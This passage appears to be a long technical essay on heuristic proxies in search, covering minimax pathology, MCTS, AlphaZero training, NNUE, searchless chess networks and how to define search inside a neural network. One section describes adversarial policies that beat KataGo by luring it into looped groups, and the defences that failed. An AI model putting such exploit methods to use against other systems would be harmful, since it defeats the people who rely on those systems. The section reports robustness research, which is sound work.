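The second function is more accurate whenever the small disks are out of place, and it halves the work for A*, but it makes greedy search expand 47 times as many states. With the first function, greedy search can always move the small disks out of the way without changing h, so it never has to go through a state with a worse score to make progress. The second function rewards putting the small disks on the target peg early, although they will have to move again to let the large ones in. Greedy search therefore explores many states with the small disks on the target peg before it tries one in which the large disks are close to getting there.

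Sliding-tile puzzles gave a similar result. Wilt and Ruml compared two tables for a 3-by-4 puzzle, each tracking six tiles. One tracked the tiles along two outer edges, and the other tracked tiles in a checkerboard pattern. A* expanded 14% more states with the checkerboard table than with the edge table, while greedy search expanded 11,583 states instead of 258.

To find out what predicts success, they measured the average percentage error of h in several problems and how well h ordered the states. They measured the ordering with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of states that h puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. It runs from −1 to 1, and random ordering would give 0. They calculated τ once against the remaining cost h* and once against the number of remaining steps. The two differ when some steps cost more than others.

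| Problem | Average error | τ with remaining cost | τ with remaining steps | Greedy search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towers of Hanoi | 29% | 0.83 | 0.83 | works |
| Sliding tiles, equal costs | 33% | 0.55 | 0.55 | works |
| TopSpin, 3 disks per turn | 26% | 0.42 | 0.42 | works |
| Sliding tiles, unequal costs | 29% | 0.49 | 0.38 | fails |
| TopSpin, 4 disks per turn | 33% | 0.27 | 0.27 | fails |
| City Navigation | 37% | 0.62 | 0.12 | fails |

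TopSpin is a ring of numbered disks in which each move reverses a short run of them. City Navigation is a road network with very short links inside cities and long ones between them. "Fails" means that greedy search expanded more states than A* did with h multiplied by a moderate weight.

τ between h and the number of remaining steps separates greedy search's successes from its failures, at a threshold of about 0.4. Without ties, a τ of 0.4 means that h puts about 70% of pairs in the right order. The average error doesn't separate them, and neither does τ between h and the remaining cost, which is higher in City Navigation, where greedy search fails, than in two of the problems where it works. Greedy search ends when it reaches a goal, so it can still need many expansions from a state with a low remaining cost if the goal is many steps away.

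The cut-off may well be different for other problems, since Wilt and Ruml chose it after seeing these results and the nearest cases on either side of it are 0.42 and 0.38.

A better-connected version of City Navigation was an exception. There, h had almost no correlation with the remaining steps, but greedy search did well because h's correlation with the remaining cost was 0.95. Within a single problem, correlation with the remaining steps was useful for choosing between tables. When Wilt and Ruml had a program build a table for the 3-by-4 puzzle by maximizing this correlation, greedy search needed 427 expansions, compared with 17,641 for an average six-tile table.

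### When deeper search gives worse decisions

In a two-player game, a program can't follow its scores straight to a goal, because the opponent chooses every other move. Shannon's method, called *minimax*, assumes the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program. In a longer search, the program applies this assumption at every level, working backwards from the scores at the end. Deeper search usually improves a chess program's play, but in 1980 Beal analyzed a simple model in which working backwards made the scores less reliable, an effect now known as *minimax pathology*.

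*Minimax Pathology and Real-Number Minimax Model* (Luštrek, 2004) sets out in full a model of this kind, in which every position is either won or lost for the player to move. A position is won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent. Suppose there are always two moves, and 38.2% of the positions at the bottom are lost. The share is then the same at every level, because a position is lost only if both of its successors are won for the opponent, and 0.618 × 0.618 = 0.382. Suppose also that the evaluation function is wrong about 10% of the positions at the bottom, independently of one another.

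One level up, a lost position has two successors that are won for the opponent. It looks lost only if the program judges both correctly, so it is misjudged with probability 1 − 0.9² = 19%. A won position with a single winning move is misjudged if the program gets that move's successor wrong and the other one right, which has probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 9%. If both moves win, the program has to get both successors wrong, and the probability is only 1%. Repeating the calculation with the new error rates gives the second level:

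| Position | Share of positions | Misjudged after one level | Misjudged after two levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost | 38.2% | 19.0% | 13.7% |
| Won, one winning move | 47.2% | 9.0% | 17.6% |
| Won, two winning moves | 14.6% | 1.0% | 3.6% |
| All | 100% | 11.7% | 14.1% |

The overall error has risen from 10% to 14.1%. With enough levels, it approaches 50%, and the program might as well toss a coin.

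Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, found the effect in a playable game that Pearl had invented. The board is a grid of randomly placed ones and zeros. Players take turns cutting it in half and discarding one half, and the last square decides who wins. Nau scored a position by counting its ones. With 15 moves left and a choice between one winning and one losing move, a program that looked one move ahead chose correctly 58.8% of the time. Looking 13 moves ahead reduced this to 50.1%.

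The scores at the bottom of the search were too accurate to be the cause. With three moves left, a program that only compared the scores of the next two positions chose correctly 94.7% of the time, and those positions are just as close to the end as the ones the 13-move search scored. Nau suspected that the cause was the random board, on which the value of one half has nothing to do with the value of the other. He therefore changed how the squares were filled in, so that positions a few moves apart tended to have similar values. In simulations of the new game with 14 moves left, the program chose correctly 87.7% of the time when it looked one move ahead and 98.1% when it looked 12 ahead.

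Chess positions also tend to resemble their neighbours, which may be why chess programs avoid the problem. *Why Minimax Works* (Luštrek, Gams and Bratko, 2005) offers an explanation that doesn't depend on this resemblance. If positions have numerical values instead of just "won" or "lost", the values are more spread out deeper in the tree. More of the positions there are clearly won or clearly lost, so a moderate error in the score seldom turns one into the other. In their model, this reduces mistakes enough to outweigh the growth of errors as scores are passed back up the tree.

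The two explanations are compatible, and neither guarantees that a real game is free of pathology. *When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) found pathology in some situations in two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah, and the eight-puzzle. It is most pronounced when there are many moves to choose from, nearby positions have unrelated values, and the evaluation function can give only a few different scores. Pathology also occurs in problems without an opponent, such as the eight-puzzle. Luštrek's *Pathology in heuristic search* found it to be common but mild in another such problem, route-finding on maps from commercial computer games.

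More recent game programs, including AlphaGo, use *Monte Carlo tree search*, which adds one position at a time to a tree and gives each move the average score of the positions found beneath it. The usual version chooses which move to explore by maximizing

Q + c√(log n / m),

where Q is the move's average score so far, m is the number of times the program has tried it, and n is the number of visits to the position it starts from. The second term favours moves the program has rarely tried, and c determines how strongly.

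Nguyen and Ramanujan (2024), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, tested this method on artificial games. In a won position, one move always keeps the win, and each of the others loses it with a fixed probability, called the critical rate, which they could set. They generated 500 games for each setting and ran the program for 10 to 100,000 steps. At a critical rate of 1, longer searches led to worse decisions whatever the other settings were. At 0.9, this happened mainly when there were many moves and c was high, and at 0.5 it almost disappeared.

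They also proved that pathology can occur at a critical rate of 1 even if the program scores every position perfectly. If c is large enough, the program explores all moves evenly. Deep in the tree, the share of won positions is nearly the same below a good move as below a bad one, so the two moves end up with nearly the same average. The proof needs an extreme value of c, at least about 330 for 100 steps, although scores only range from 0 to 1. In the experiments, much smaller values were often enough.

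Chess positions vary in how unforgiving they are. Nguyen and Ramanujan estimated that 40–50% of the positions they sampled had a critical rate above 0.9, but they didn't show that Monte Carlo tree search plays chess worse when given more time. They advise plotting the accuracy of the method's decisions against the amount of search before relying on it.

### What to report about a proxy

Anyone who measures a proxy should report how much computation it takes, how large its error is, how well it orders the alternatives and which decisions it changes. Counting only expanded states can hide the time spent computing the proxy. The fifteen-puzzle tables, for example, cut the search 1,038-fold but made the program only about six times faster. *Rational deployment of multiple heuristics in optimal state-space search* (2018) treats time spent computing heuristic functions and time spent expanding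 states as a trade-off for the program to manage.

Anyone reporting a proxy's error should also state whether it is an overestimate or an underestimate, since overestimates can make A* lose its guarantee of finding an optimal solution. They should also indicate roughly how many near-optimal solutions the problem has, because this affects how much extra search the error causes. In Gripper, an error of 1 is enough to make A* expand half the states, while in a tree with a single solution the same error hardly matters.

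You can estimate how well a proxy orders states without solving every problem. For TopSpin, Wilt and Ruml searched backwards from the goal through 10,000 states to get their true distances, then compared h with those distances on a tenth of the states. But a good overall ordering doesn't ensure good choices. Ten moves form 45 pairs. A proxy that swaps only the best two moves gets 44 pairs right and has a τ of 0.96, but a program that plays its top-ranked move will never play the best one. A proxy that always ranks the best move first and orders the other nine at random has an average τ of only 0.2, but the program will always play the best move.

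A proxy's effect on decisions therefore needs a separate test. A researcher can replace the proxy with a constant or a simpler estimate, run the program on the same positions, and count how many choices change and how many of the new choices are worse. The same test applies to value estimates decoded from language models, which may be accurate without affecting what the model does. The test should cover several amounts of search. In Nau's first game, testing only a program that looked one move ahead would have overstated the proxy's usefulness to a program that looked 13 moves ahead.

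## Training a network to predict what a search would find

Shannon chose his chess program's piece values by hand. Programmers also wrote evaluation functions by hand for strong chess and shogi programs, but nobody found a successful one for Go, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026). A program can instead learn its evaluation function from its own search. Outside the pathological cases of the previous section, looking a few moves ahead gives a better score than scoring the position directly, so the program can adjust its direct score to match the one from the search.

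In the 1950s, Arthur Samuel, a researcher at IBM, wrote a checkers program that learned to predict the result of its own search. The program scored a position by adding up weighted features, such as how many pieces each side had. It then searched a few moves ahead with minimax and changed the weights to bring the direct score closer to the searched one. A function that gives every position the same score would agree perfectly with any search that uses it, so Samuel fixed the weight for piece advantage to keep the scores related to winning.

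### Learning from the next position

*Temporal-difference learning* doesn't need a search for each adjustment, only the next position in the game. Let v(s) estimate White's expected result from position s, where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If both sides keep to the same way of playing, the expected result before a move is the average of the expected results after it. If the game goes from s to s′, then v(s′) is a noisy sample of what v(s) ought to be, and the error is

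δ = v(s′) − v(s).

To reduce δ²/2, treat v(s′) as fixed. The slope with respect to v(s) is then −δ, and a small step of size α against the slope gives

v(s) ← v(s) + α(v(s′) − v(s)).

When the game ends, the actual result replaces v(s′). In tasks that give rewards along the way, the target is r + γv(s′), where r is the reward for the step and γ discounts later rewards.

Suppose v(s) = 0.5 + 0.03p + 0.01m, where p is White's lead in pawns and m is the number of extra legal moves White has. With p = 2 and m = 4, v(s) is 0.60. After the next move the function gives 0.70, so the difference δ is 0.10. The program changes each weight by α × δ × the feature it multiplies. With α = 0.01, the pawn weight rises by 0.002 to 0.032 and the mobility weight by 0.004 to 0.014. This raises the first position's score to 0.62 and also changes the scores of all other positions with extra pawns or moves. A neural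 network learns in the same way, but uses the slope of its output with respect to each weight in place of the feature.

Results spread backwards over many games. Suppose position A always leads to B, B to C, and C to a win for White. If a program stores a separate value for each position, starts every value at 0.5 and uses α = 0.1, the first game raises only C, to 0.55. The second raises B to 0.505 and C to 0.595. A doesn't rise until the third.

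Chess networks usually score a position for the player about to move, so the program has to convert the score to the other player's side after each move. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) train a chess network that plays without search in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, using the error (1 − v(s′)) − v(s), where v(s) is the score before a move and 1 − v(s′) is the score after it for the player who moved.

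### AlphaZero's loop

AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Its network outputs a policy P(s,a) and a value v(s), and AlphaZero uses both in a Monte Carlo tree search.

The value output scores each position that the search adds to its tree. To choose which move to explore, AlphaZero maximizes a formula that includes the policy:

Q(s,a) + c × P(s,a) × √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a)).

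Here Q(s,a) is the average value found after move a, N(s,a) is the number of visits to that move, and the sum is the total number of visits to all moves from s. This is the PUCT rule. *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020) gives it in full, including a version in which the exploration constant c grows slowly with the number of visits. The exploration term is again larger for rarely visited moves, but it is now also proportional to the policy's probability for the move. The search therefore starts with the moves the policy rates as most probable, but soon shifts its visits to other moves if the values it finds are low.

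Take a position with three moves and set c = 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the average value found after each move never changes. The rule then distributes the first 100 visits like this:

| Move | Policy before the search | Average value Q | Visits | Score for the next visit | Training target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.50 | 39 | 0.650 | 0.39 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.60 | 59 | 0.650 | 0.59 |
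| C | 0.10 | 0.30 | 2 | 0.633 | 0.02 |

The policy gave A a higher probability than B, but the search found that B was better and visited it more often. AlphaZero normally plays the most-visited move, which here is B. The scores in the fifth column are nearly equal because each visit to a move lowers its exploration term, until another move's score is as high. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) describes an alternative policy that makes these scores exactly equal.

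The last column is each move's share of the visits, and the network learns to predict it. Training reduces the cross-entropy

−Σ_a π(a) log P(s,a),

where π(a) is the target for move a. With the old policy this is about 0.96, and it reaches its minimum of 0.76 when the policy matches the target exactly. One forward pass then gives the probabilities that previously took a search of 100 visits. The network learns from millions of positions, so it can also make such predictions for positions that no search has examined.

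The next search starts from the improved policy. With priors of 0.39, 0.59 and 0.02 and the same values, A gets 22 of the next 100 visits, B gets 78 and C gets none. David Wu, who created KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, describes this loop in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. The network plays better with search than without it, so retraining the network on games played with search improves its moves and makes the next search stronger.

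*Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) shows mathematically that the visit counts approximate the policy that maximizes the average value minus a penalty for departing from the network's existing policy. The training target is therefore a compromise between that existing policy and what the search found.

The value output learns from each game's final result instead of from the next position's estimate. Wu notes that a game gives plenty of information about which moves work but only one final result, so the value output learns more slowly. He compensated by playing more games and training the policy on fewer positions from each.

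Miłosz and colleagues give two reasons why a policy that predicts visit counts perfectly may not be the best one for playing without search. Visit counts are only a noisy guide to the best move for a player who can't search afterwards, and the training games come from a stronger player, who reaches different positions. When they trained a network further on games it played without search, its accuracy on chess puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, with little or no change in its playing strength.

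### A network cheap enough to run at every position

AlphaZero's network is accurate but slow. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), AlphaZero evaluated 80,000 chess positions a second, while its opponent Stockfish evaluated 70 million with the hand-written evaluation function it had at the time. AlphaZero needed far fewer positions because its network guided the search toward promising moves.

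Stockfish's developers later replaced the hand-written evaluation function with a neural network too, but they kept a search that examines millions of positions a second and chose a network small enough to run at that speed. Yu Nasu had introduced the network's design, NNUE (efficiently updatable neural network), for shogi in 2018. Stockfish's network learned from the value estimates of an earlier version that used the hand-written function, according to Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*.

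NNUE saves work because consecutive positions in a search differ by only one move. Its inputs are yes-or-no facts such as "White's king is on g1 and a white knight is on f3". An early chess version has 64 × 64 × 10 = 40,960 such facts for each king, but at most 30 of them are true at once, one for each piece other than the kings. The first layer adds up a column of weights for every true fact. When a knight moves from g1 to f3, with the king elsewhere, one fact becomes false and another becomes true, so the program only has to subtract one column and add another. With three sums instead of the usual hundreds, the calculation might be:

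```
sums before the move          12   -4    7
subtract "knight on g1"       -3   -1   +2
add "knight on f3"            +5   -1    0
sums after the move           14   -6    9
```

The result is exactly the same as adding up all the columns again. With 256 sums and 30 pieces, starting over takes 7,680 additions, while the update takes 512 additions and subtractions. A capture removes one more column. If a king moves, all the facts about that king change, and the program has to recalculate the sums that depend on them. The later layers are small enough to run in full every time.

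### Playing without the search

Ruoss and colleagues tested how well a network could play chess by predicting Stockfish's evaluations. They collected positions from 10 million human games and ran Stockfish 16 for 50 milliseconds on every legal move. This gave 15.3 billion values and would have taken a single processor about 24 years. They trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict the winning chances that Stockfish gave each move. To play, the program runs the network once for each legal move and chooses the move with the highest predicted value.

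Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings. A player rated d points above an opponent should score about 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) points per game, which is 0.91 for a lead of 400. These ratings come from a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran between programs, and from a later one by Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, who tied their ratings to the same scale:

| Network | Policy alone | Value estimates, one move ahead | Tree search, 400 simulations |
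|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero, tested by Ruoss and colleagues | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| Leela Chess Zero, tested by Monroe and colleagues | 2374 | 2466 | – |
| Transformer trained on Stockfish's values | – | 2299 | – |

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Ruoss and colleagues tested a Leela policy without search. It was 566 Elo points weaker than the same program with 400 simulations, so it should score about 4% in games between the two. Their own transformer was 412 points weaker than the version of Stockfish that supplied its training data.

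Researchers describe all the programs in the first two columns as searchless, but under the definition used here, the programs in the second column search one move deep, because they score every legal move and play the best one. The network itself may not be searching. Only the policy column measures play from a single forward pass.

The ratings also depend on the opponents. On the website Lichess, the transformer reached 2895 in fast games against humans but 2299 against other programs. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) reports that one Lichess account using only Leela's policy reached over 2600. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports a rating of only 2099 in blitz games for another Leela policy, although it chose its first five moves partly at random. Ruoss and colleagues call their transformer's play grandmaster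 level, but Miłosz and colleagues avoid the label because nobody has tested these networks against humans in slow tournament games.

Good play also doesn't require a good ranking of all the moves. Ruoss and colleagues found that a smaller network, with 9 million parameters, picked Stockfish's best move 63% of the time, although Kendall's τ between its ranking and Stockfish's was only 0.26. The estimates were least useful in positions that were already won. The training data gave every forced checkmate a winning chance of 100%, however many moves it took, so the program could switch from one winning plan to another without finishing the game. Ruoss and colleagues had to add a rule to use Stockfish when the top five moves all scored above 99%.

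Search still adds a great deal to the newest networks. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) rates one network at 1,658 on its policy alone and at 3,251 with 100,000 searches a move (on a different scale from the table). The last tenfold increase in search added only 137 points, far less than earlier tenfold increases. The networks in Monroe and colleagues' study helped Leela beat Stockfish in several computer tournaments, but Leela used search in those games. The strongest engines of 2025 and 2026 combine search with a learned evaluation and are still much stronger than a network using a single forward pass.

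### Misjudged groups in Go

A high rating describes average performance, and an opponent can look for positions where the estimates are badly wrong. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to find such positions in games against KataGo. It learned much as AlphaZero does, except that it always played against a frozen copy of KataGo and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

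In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling the last empty point next to it. The attacking program gets KataGo to build a large group that loops back on itself, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attacker otherwise plays poorly and loses to human amateurs. A Go expert on the team learned the trick from the attacker's games and won more than 90% of the time against a top-ranked KataGo bot, without help from a computer.

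Wu's explanation is that the network relies on rules of thumb that work for ordinary groups. One rule is to count how many of the four corners around an enclosed empty point, or *eye*, the opponent controls to determine whether the eye protects the group. In a group that forms a loop, an eye that fails this test can still protect the group. Such groups are rare in KataGo's games against itself, so training did little to correct the mistake.

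More search makes the attack less successful but doesn't stop it. The attack won every game against KataGo without search and 97% of games at 4,096 visits a move, where Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is far stronger than the best humans. At 10 million visits, which take over an hour a move on good home hardware, it still won 72% of 50 games. The search scores new positions with the same network, so if the capture lies beyond the end of the search, its scores repeat the same error about the loop across many positions, and averaging them doesn't remove it.

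KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with looped groups. The original attack soon stopped working, but Wang and colleagues trained it further and won 47% of games against the new network at 4,096 visits. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences. One was KataGo's own training on such positions, which had continued. Another was nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to train against each other. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points, with a transformer that can connect distant parts of the board directly. Each defended program lost many games to a newly trained attack:

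| Defended program | Visits a move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research. The attacks in the table all use looped groups. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that makes KataGo give away two stones for no reason. This attack won 91% of games at 512 visits but was much less effective when KataGo searched more.

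Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, mixed convolutional and transformer layers. This reduced the original attack's success rate from 70% to 24% in a test based on 24 of that attack's games. However, the defences Tseng and colleagues tested also did well against old attacks but failed against new ones. Wu says KataGo now judges the vast majority of looped positions correctly, but he considers the underlying problem unsolved because there are too many possible combinations of groups to cover with examples.

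### What playing strength leaves open

Training on visit counts or on Stockfish's values rewards a network only for its outputs, which it may learn to produce either by searching or by applying heuristic rules. Ruoss and colleagues argue that their transformer can't have memorized its answers, since almost every new game soon reaches positions that weren't in the training data. That excludes a lookup table, but it doesn't show that the network searches, because heuristic rules also work on new positions.

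When Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters fixed, the network solved 55% of puzzles with two layers and about 80% with 8, 16 or 32. This doesn't show whether the network searches, because extra layers allow both more steps of look-ahead and more complicated rules.

Solving puzzles isn't necessarily a better test of search than ratings are, even though the solutions often run several moves deep. When Miłosz and colleagues trained a network on puzzles alone, its puzzle-solving improved more than that of any other version they tested, but its rating fell by about 260 points. A blunder doesn't show that a program isn't searching, either, since KataGo lost to the looped groups while running a search of millions of visits.

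Two networks could output the same probabilities as each other for the moves in every position. They would then have the same training loss and rating, even if one compared possible continuations and the other applied rules to the current board.

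## Deciding what would count as search inside a network

A researcher looking for search in a network's internal computations needs to know what counts as search, but the proposed definitions conflict even for simple systems. A program that solves linear equations, for example, meets some of these definitions but not others.

### Selection and control

On the narrowest definition, a process searches if it evaluates several candidates and returns the best one. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (Vendrov, 2022) uses this definition and treats search as a matter of degree, so a process that considers more candidates searches more. It equates search with what *Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) calls selection.

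A selection process can try an option, evaluate it, and then try another, as a program does when it tests thousands of bridge designs in a simulator. Only its final choice matters. A control process gets one attempt. A heat-seeking missile, for example, can't go back to try a different turn. It may have a simple model of where its target is going, but Demski expects it to calculate its steering from a formula without comparing options.

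Selection and control often occur together. A chess program is a controller during a game, because it can't take moves back, but it chooses each move by selection. A good search algorithm also contains a kind of controller, which decides what to evaluate next and can't recover the computing time each evaluation uses. Demski considers the distinction rough and says he is still somewhat confused about it.

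NicholasKees and janus suggest counting bits to measure how much of a choice comes from selection. Picking one plan out of 1,024 means halving the options ten times, which is 10 bits. If a heuristic rule excludes all but 32 plans without evaluating any of them, the rule supplies 5 bits and comparing the remaining plans supplies the other 5. If a better rule leaves only two plans, the comparison supplies 1 bit. A network could therefore do a little search even if nearly all of its skill comes from rules.

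### Searching over something other than solutions

The candidates need not be complete solutions. NicholasKees and janus point out that chess masters remember real positions better than novices do because they store familiar groups of pieces as single units. The advantage disappears when the pieces are placed at random. A network that compresses positions similarly could compare plans without representing any whole board. It could also search over constraints. When a chess player faces a serious threat, every good plan has to deal with it, so identifying the threat rules out many moves at once. A researcher who looks only for future board positions in a network's activations would miss both kinds of search.

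John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search*, also rejects the view that search means producing whole plans and discarding the bad ones. For example, someone with a full calendar who needs groceries first finds a free hour, then picks a shop near where they will be at that time. Even A* doesn't compare complete routes from Los Angeles to Seattle. It finds routes to places in between and uses a heuristic function to decide which to extend.

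Wentworth defines general-purpose search as a process that takes in any problem from a broad range and returns a plan that solves it. Such a process needs heuristics for new problems. It can generate them by dropping constraints from the problem, as Pearl described. It can also reuse heuristics, because they tend to depend more on the environment than on the goal. For instance, straight-line distance helps find a route to any town.

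This definition describes what a process achieves but not how it works. In a comment on the essay, Oliver Sourbut objects that the definition seems to cover fitting a line to data by inverting a matrix, which solves a whole class of problems without comparing options. Vendrov makes the same objection using Gauss-Jordan elimination, a standard procedure for solving linear equations. Wentworth replies that methods specific to a small number of problems don't count as search. But then a program that examines millions of chess positions might not count either, since it can only play chess.

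When judging a network's internals, it is clearer to treat generality as a separate property from search. A process that evaluates alternatives and chooses among them is searching even if it solves only one kind of problem. Wentworth's examples show that the alternatives may be subgoals, constraints or partial plans.

### Proxies without search, and search without proxies

Search programs owe so much of their efficiency to cheap proxies that one might take the use of cheap regularities as the mark of search. A regularity here is any pattern in a problem that lets a quick calculation replace a slow one. Six simple systems show how well this proposal works:

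| System | Does it use a cheap regularity? | Does it evaluate alternatives? |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table of memorized answers | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes: a room below the target temperature needs heat | No |
| Image classifier | Yes: textures and shapes indicate what is in the picture | Not in general |
| Hill climbing on a single peak | Yes: going uphill leads to the top | Only the neighbouring squares |
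| A* with Manhattan distance | Yes | Yes |
| Brute-force inversion of a hash | No | Yes |

The hill-climbing and hash examples come from *Searching for Search (old)*, a set of draft notes on learned search. If a landscape has only one peak, a climber who always steps to a higher neighbouring square will reach the top, so exploring several paths would bring little benefit.

A cryptographic hash is at the other extreme. It turns an input into a scrambled number and is designed so that nobody can work backwards from the number to the input. Trying one input gives you no information about whether the next will work, so the only method is pure search, trying every input with no proxy to guide you.

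Image classifiers are a counterexample of the opposite kind. They depend heavily on regularities that take little computation to detect, and layer by layer they narrow an enormous range of possible pictures down to one label. Yet Hubinger and colleagues say that image classifiers generally don't perform optimization themselves.

A defender of the proposal can reply that brute force works only in small spaces. At a billion attempts a second, a computer can try all 2^40 inputs to a hash in about 18 minutes, but 2^80 inputs would take 38 million years. Chess has far more than 2^80 lines of play, so a network that searches many moves ahead must avoid examining most of them. Proxies are therefore close to necessary for search in large spaces, but they aren't sufficient, because a network can also feed a proxy into a fixed rule. Good evidence that a chess network has no proxy would count strongly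 against search, while finding a proxy would be much weaker evidence for it.

### A working test

The working test used here comes from none of these authors. It asks whether a network searches with the help of a cheap proxy, and it has four conditions:

1. An internal quantity predicts the outcome of a longer computation.
2. The network computes this quantity with less work than the longer computation would take.
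3. The network forms the quantity for at least two alternatives.
4. The network's choice depends causally on comparing the results.

Suppose a network at a junction in a maze represents the exit as 12 steps away through the left opening and 7 through the right, and turns right. An ordinary program can check these distances by solving the maze. The network meets the first two conditions if its distances are roughly correct and took less work to compute than solving the maze. It meets the third because it has a distance for each opening.

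The fourth condition needs interventions. A researcher changes the numbers inside the network and observes which way it turns. A network that compares the distances should respond differently from one with a fixed rule, such as "turn right if the right-hand distance is below 10":

| Left distance | Right distance | Network that compares | Network with the fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7 | right | right |
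| 12 | 20 | left | left |
| 3 | 7 | left | right |
| 22 | 17 | right | left |

The intervention in the second row changes both networks' choices, so by itself it would show only that the right-hand distance matters. The interventions in the last two rows distinguish the networks. Lowering the left distance changes the choice only if the network compares the two distances, and adding 10 to both changes it only if the network uses the rule.

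The network's final output can't serve as the internal quantity. AlphaZero's policy network is trained to predict the visit counts of a search, and it gives a probability for every move in one forward pass. If those probabilities could serve as the internal quantity, nearly every policy network trained this way would count as searching, whatever happened inside it.

Even with this exclusion, the test is easy to pass. A network could pass by rating each move with a simple rule, such as adding points for captures, and choosing the highest-rated move, but this is only a search one move deep. A stronger test also requires that further computing steps improve the choice, by revising the evaluations or extending them to later moves. Improvement alone isn't enough, because a program that calculates a square root by successive approximation also gets closer to the answer with every step, without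 comparing alternatives.

Brute force is certainly search, but it fails the test because it uses no proxy. To test for search of any kind, you can drop the first two conditions and require only that the network evaluates alternatives and that its choice depends on comparing them.

Planning needs a separate definition. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) defines it for language models by two causal conditions. The model must have an internal representation of a later word that causes it to produce that word, and the same representation must cause it to produce a context in which the word fits. Predicting a later word from the model's activations isn't enough, because a probe could do that even for a model that only counts by twos (0, 2, 4, 6).

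Hanna and Ameisen illustrate the second condition with "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model might represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", but it can write "is" without the answer. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) similarly requires the representation of a future word to influence the words before it. A model can meet either definition by representing only one future word, so evidence of planning in this sense is not yet evidence of search, which also requires the model to compare that word with another.

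### Whether training favours search

One reason to expect networks to learn search is that a search procedure can be a short description of complicated behaviour. A standard measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. *Deep learning as program synthesis* explains how Solomonoff's ideal learner uses this measure to prefer simple hypotheses. Suppose the way through a maze passes 100,000 junctions with two exits each. Writing down every turn takes 100,000 bits, whereas a program that can solve any maze might take 5,000. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that training might produce the general program even from a single maze if it favoured short descriptions strongly enough.

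Vendrov objects that you can't tell from a program's length how long it takes to run. One of the shortest sorting programs shuffles a list at random until it is in order, which takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average for ten items. The people who train a network decide in advance how much computation it can use. Vendrov's example is 50 serial steps with 100 million multiplications and additions in each. Training adjusts the weights to give the best answers within that limit, so search has to improve the answers more than other uses of the same computation would.

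For example, a chess network might divide its computation equally among rating 20 moves, or use all of it to judge the position once. Training would favour the search only if comparing 20 rough ratings produced better moves than the single careful judgement.

Hubinger and colleagues partly agree. They expect that penalising computing time will favour heuristics worked out during training, and they note that developers use far more computation to train most models than to run them. They also conjecture that the smallest circuit that solves a problem is never a mesa-optimizer.

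Mingard, Rees and colleagues, in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, found that networks learning to classify strings of ones and zeros favour functions that are simple in some sense. A function here is a mapping from inputs to outputs, so a network that searches and one that uses rules may compute exactly the same function. If they do, the function's simplicity can't explain why training would produce one network instead of the other.

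Wentworth replies to Vendrov that search can be more efficient than brute force. A network that can generate heuristics for new problems can avoid most of the evaluations. It can also use the same procedure for a problem and its parts. For example, a procedure that finds a route to Seattle can also find the route to Sacramento on the way. In the comments, Vendrov says the point about heuristics made him substantially more inclined to expect something like A* inside networks. But he thinks reusing a procedure helps only recurrent networks. He also still rejects the argument from short descriptions, because he believes gradient descent favours small weights, which need not produce a short program.

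The two sides come closest to agreeing on tasks with few shortcuts. Vendrov allows that training might produce search in an agent that has to solve randomly generated mazes, because heuristics have little to exploit there. The draft notes add other conditions that favour search, such as opponents that also search, a need for the best solution rather than an acceptable one, and a task where even a little search is better than none.

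Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, created a task of this kind. They gave small transformers a start, a goal and a list of one-way connections between points, and trained them to name the next point on a path to the goal. When the connections were generated at random, most problems needed only one or two steps of look-ahead, and a network trained on these problems did poorly on longer ones. They then designed training problems where shortcuts didn't help and all distances were equally common. A six-layer network trained on these solved new problems almost perfectly.

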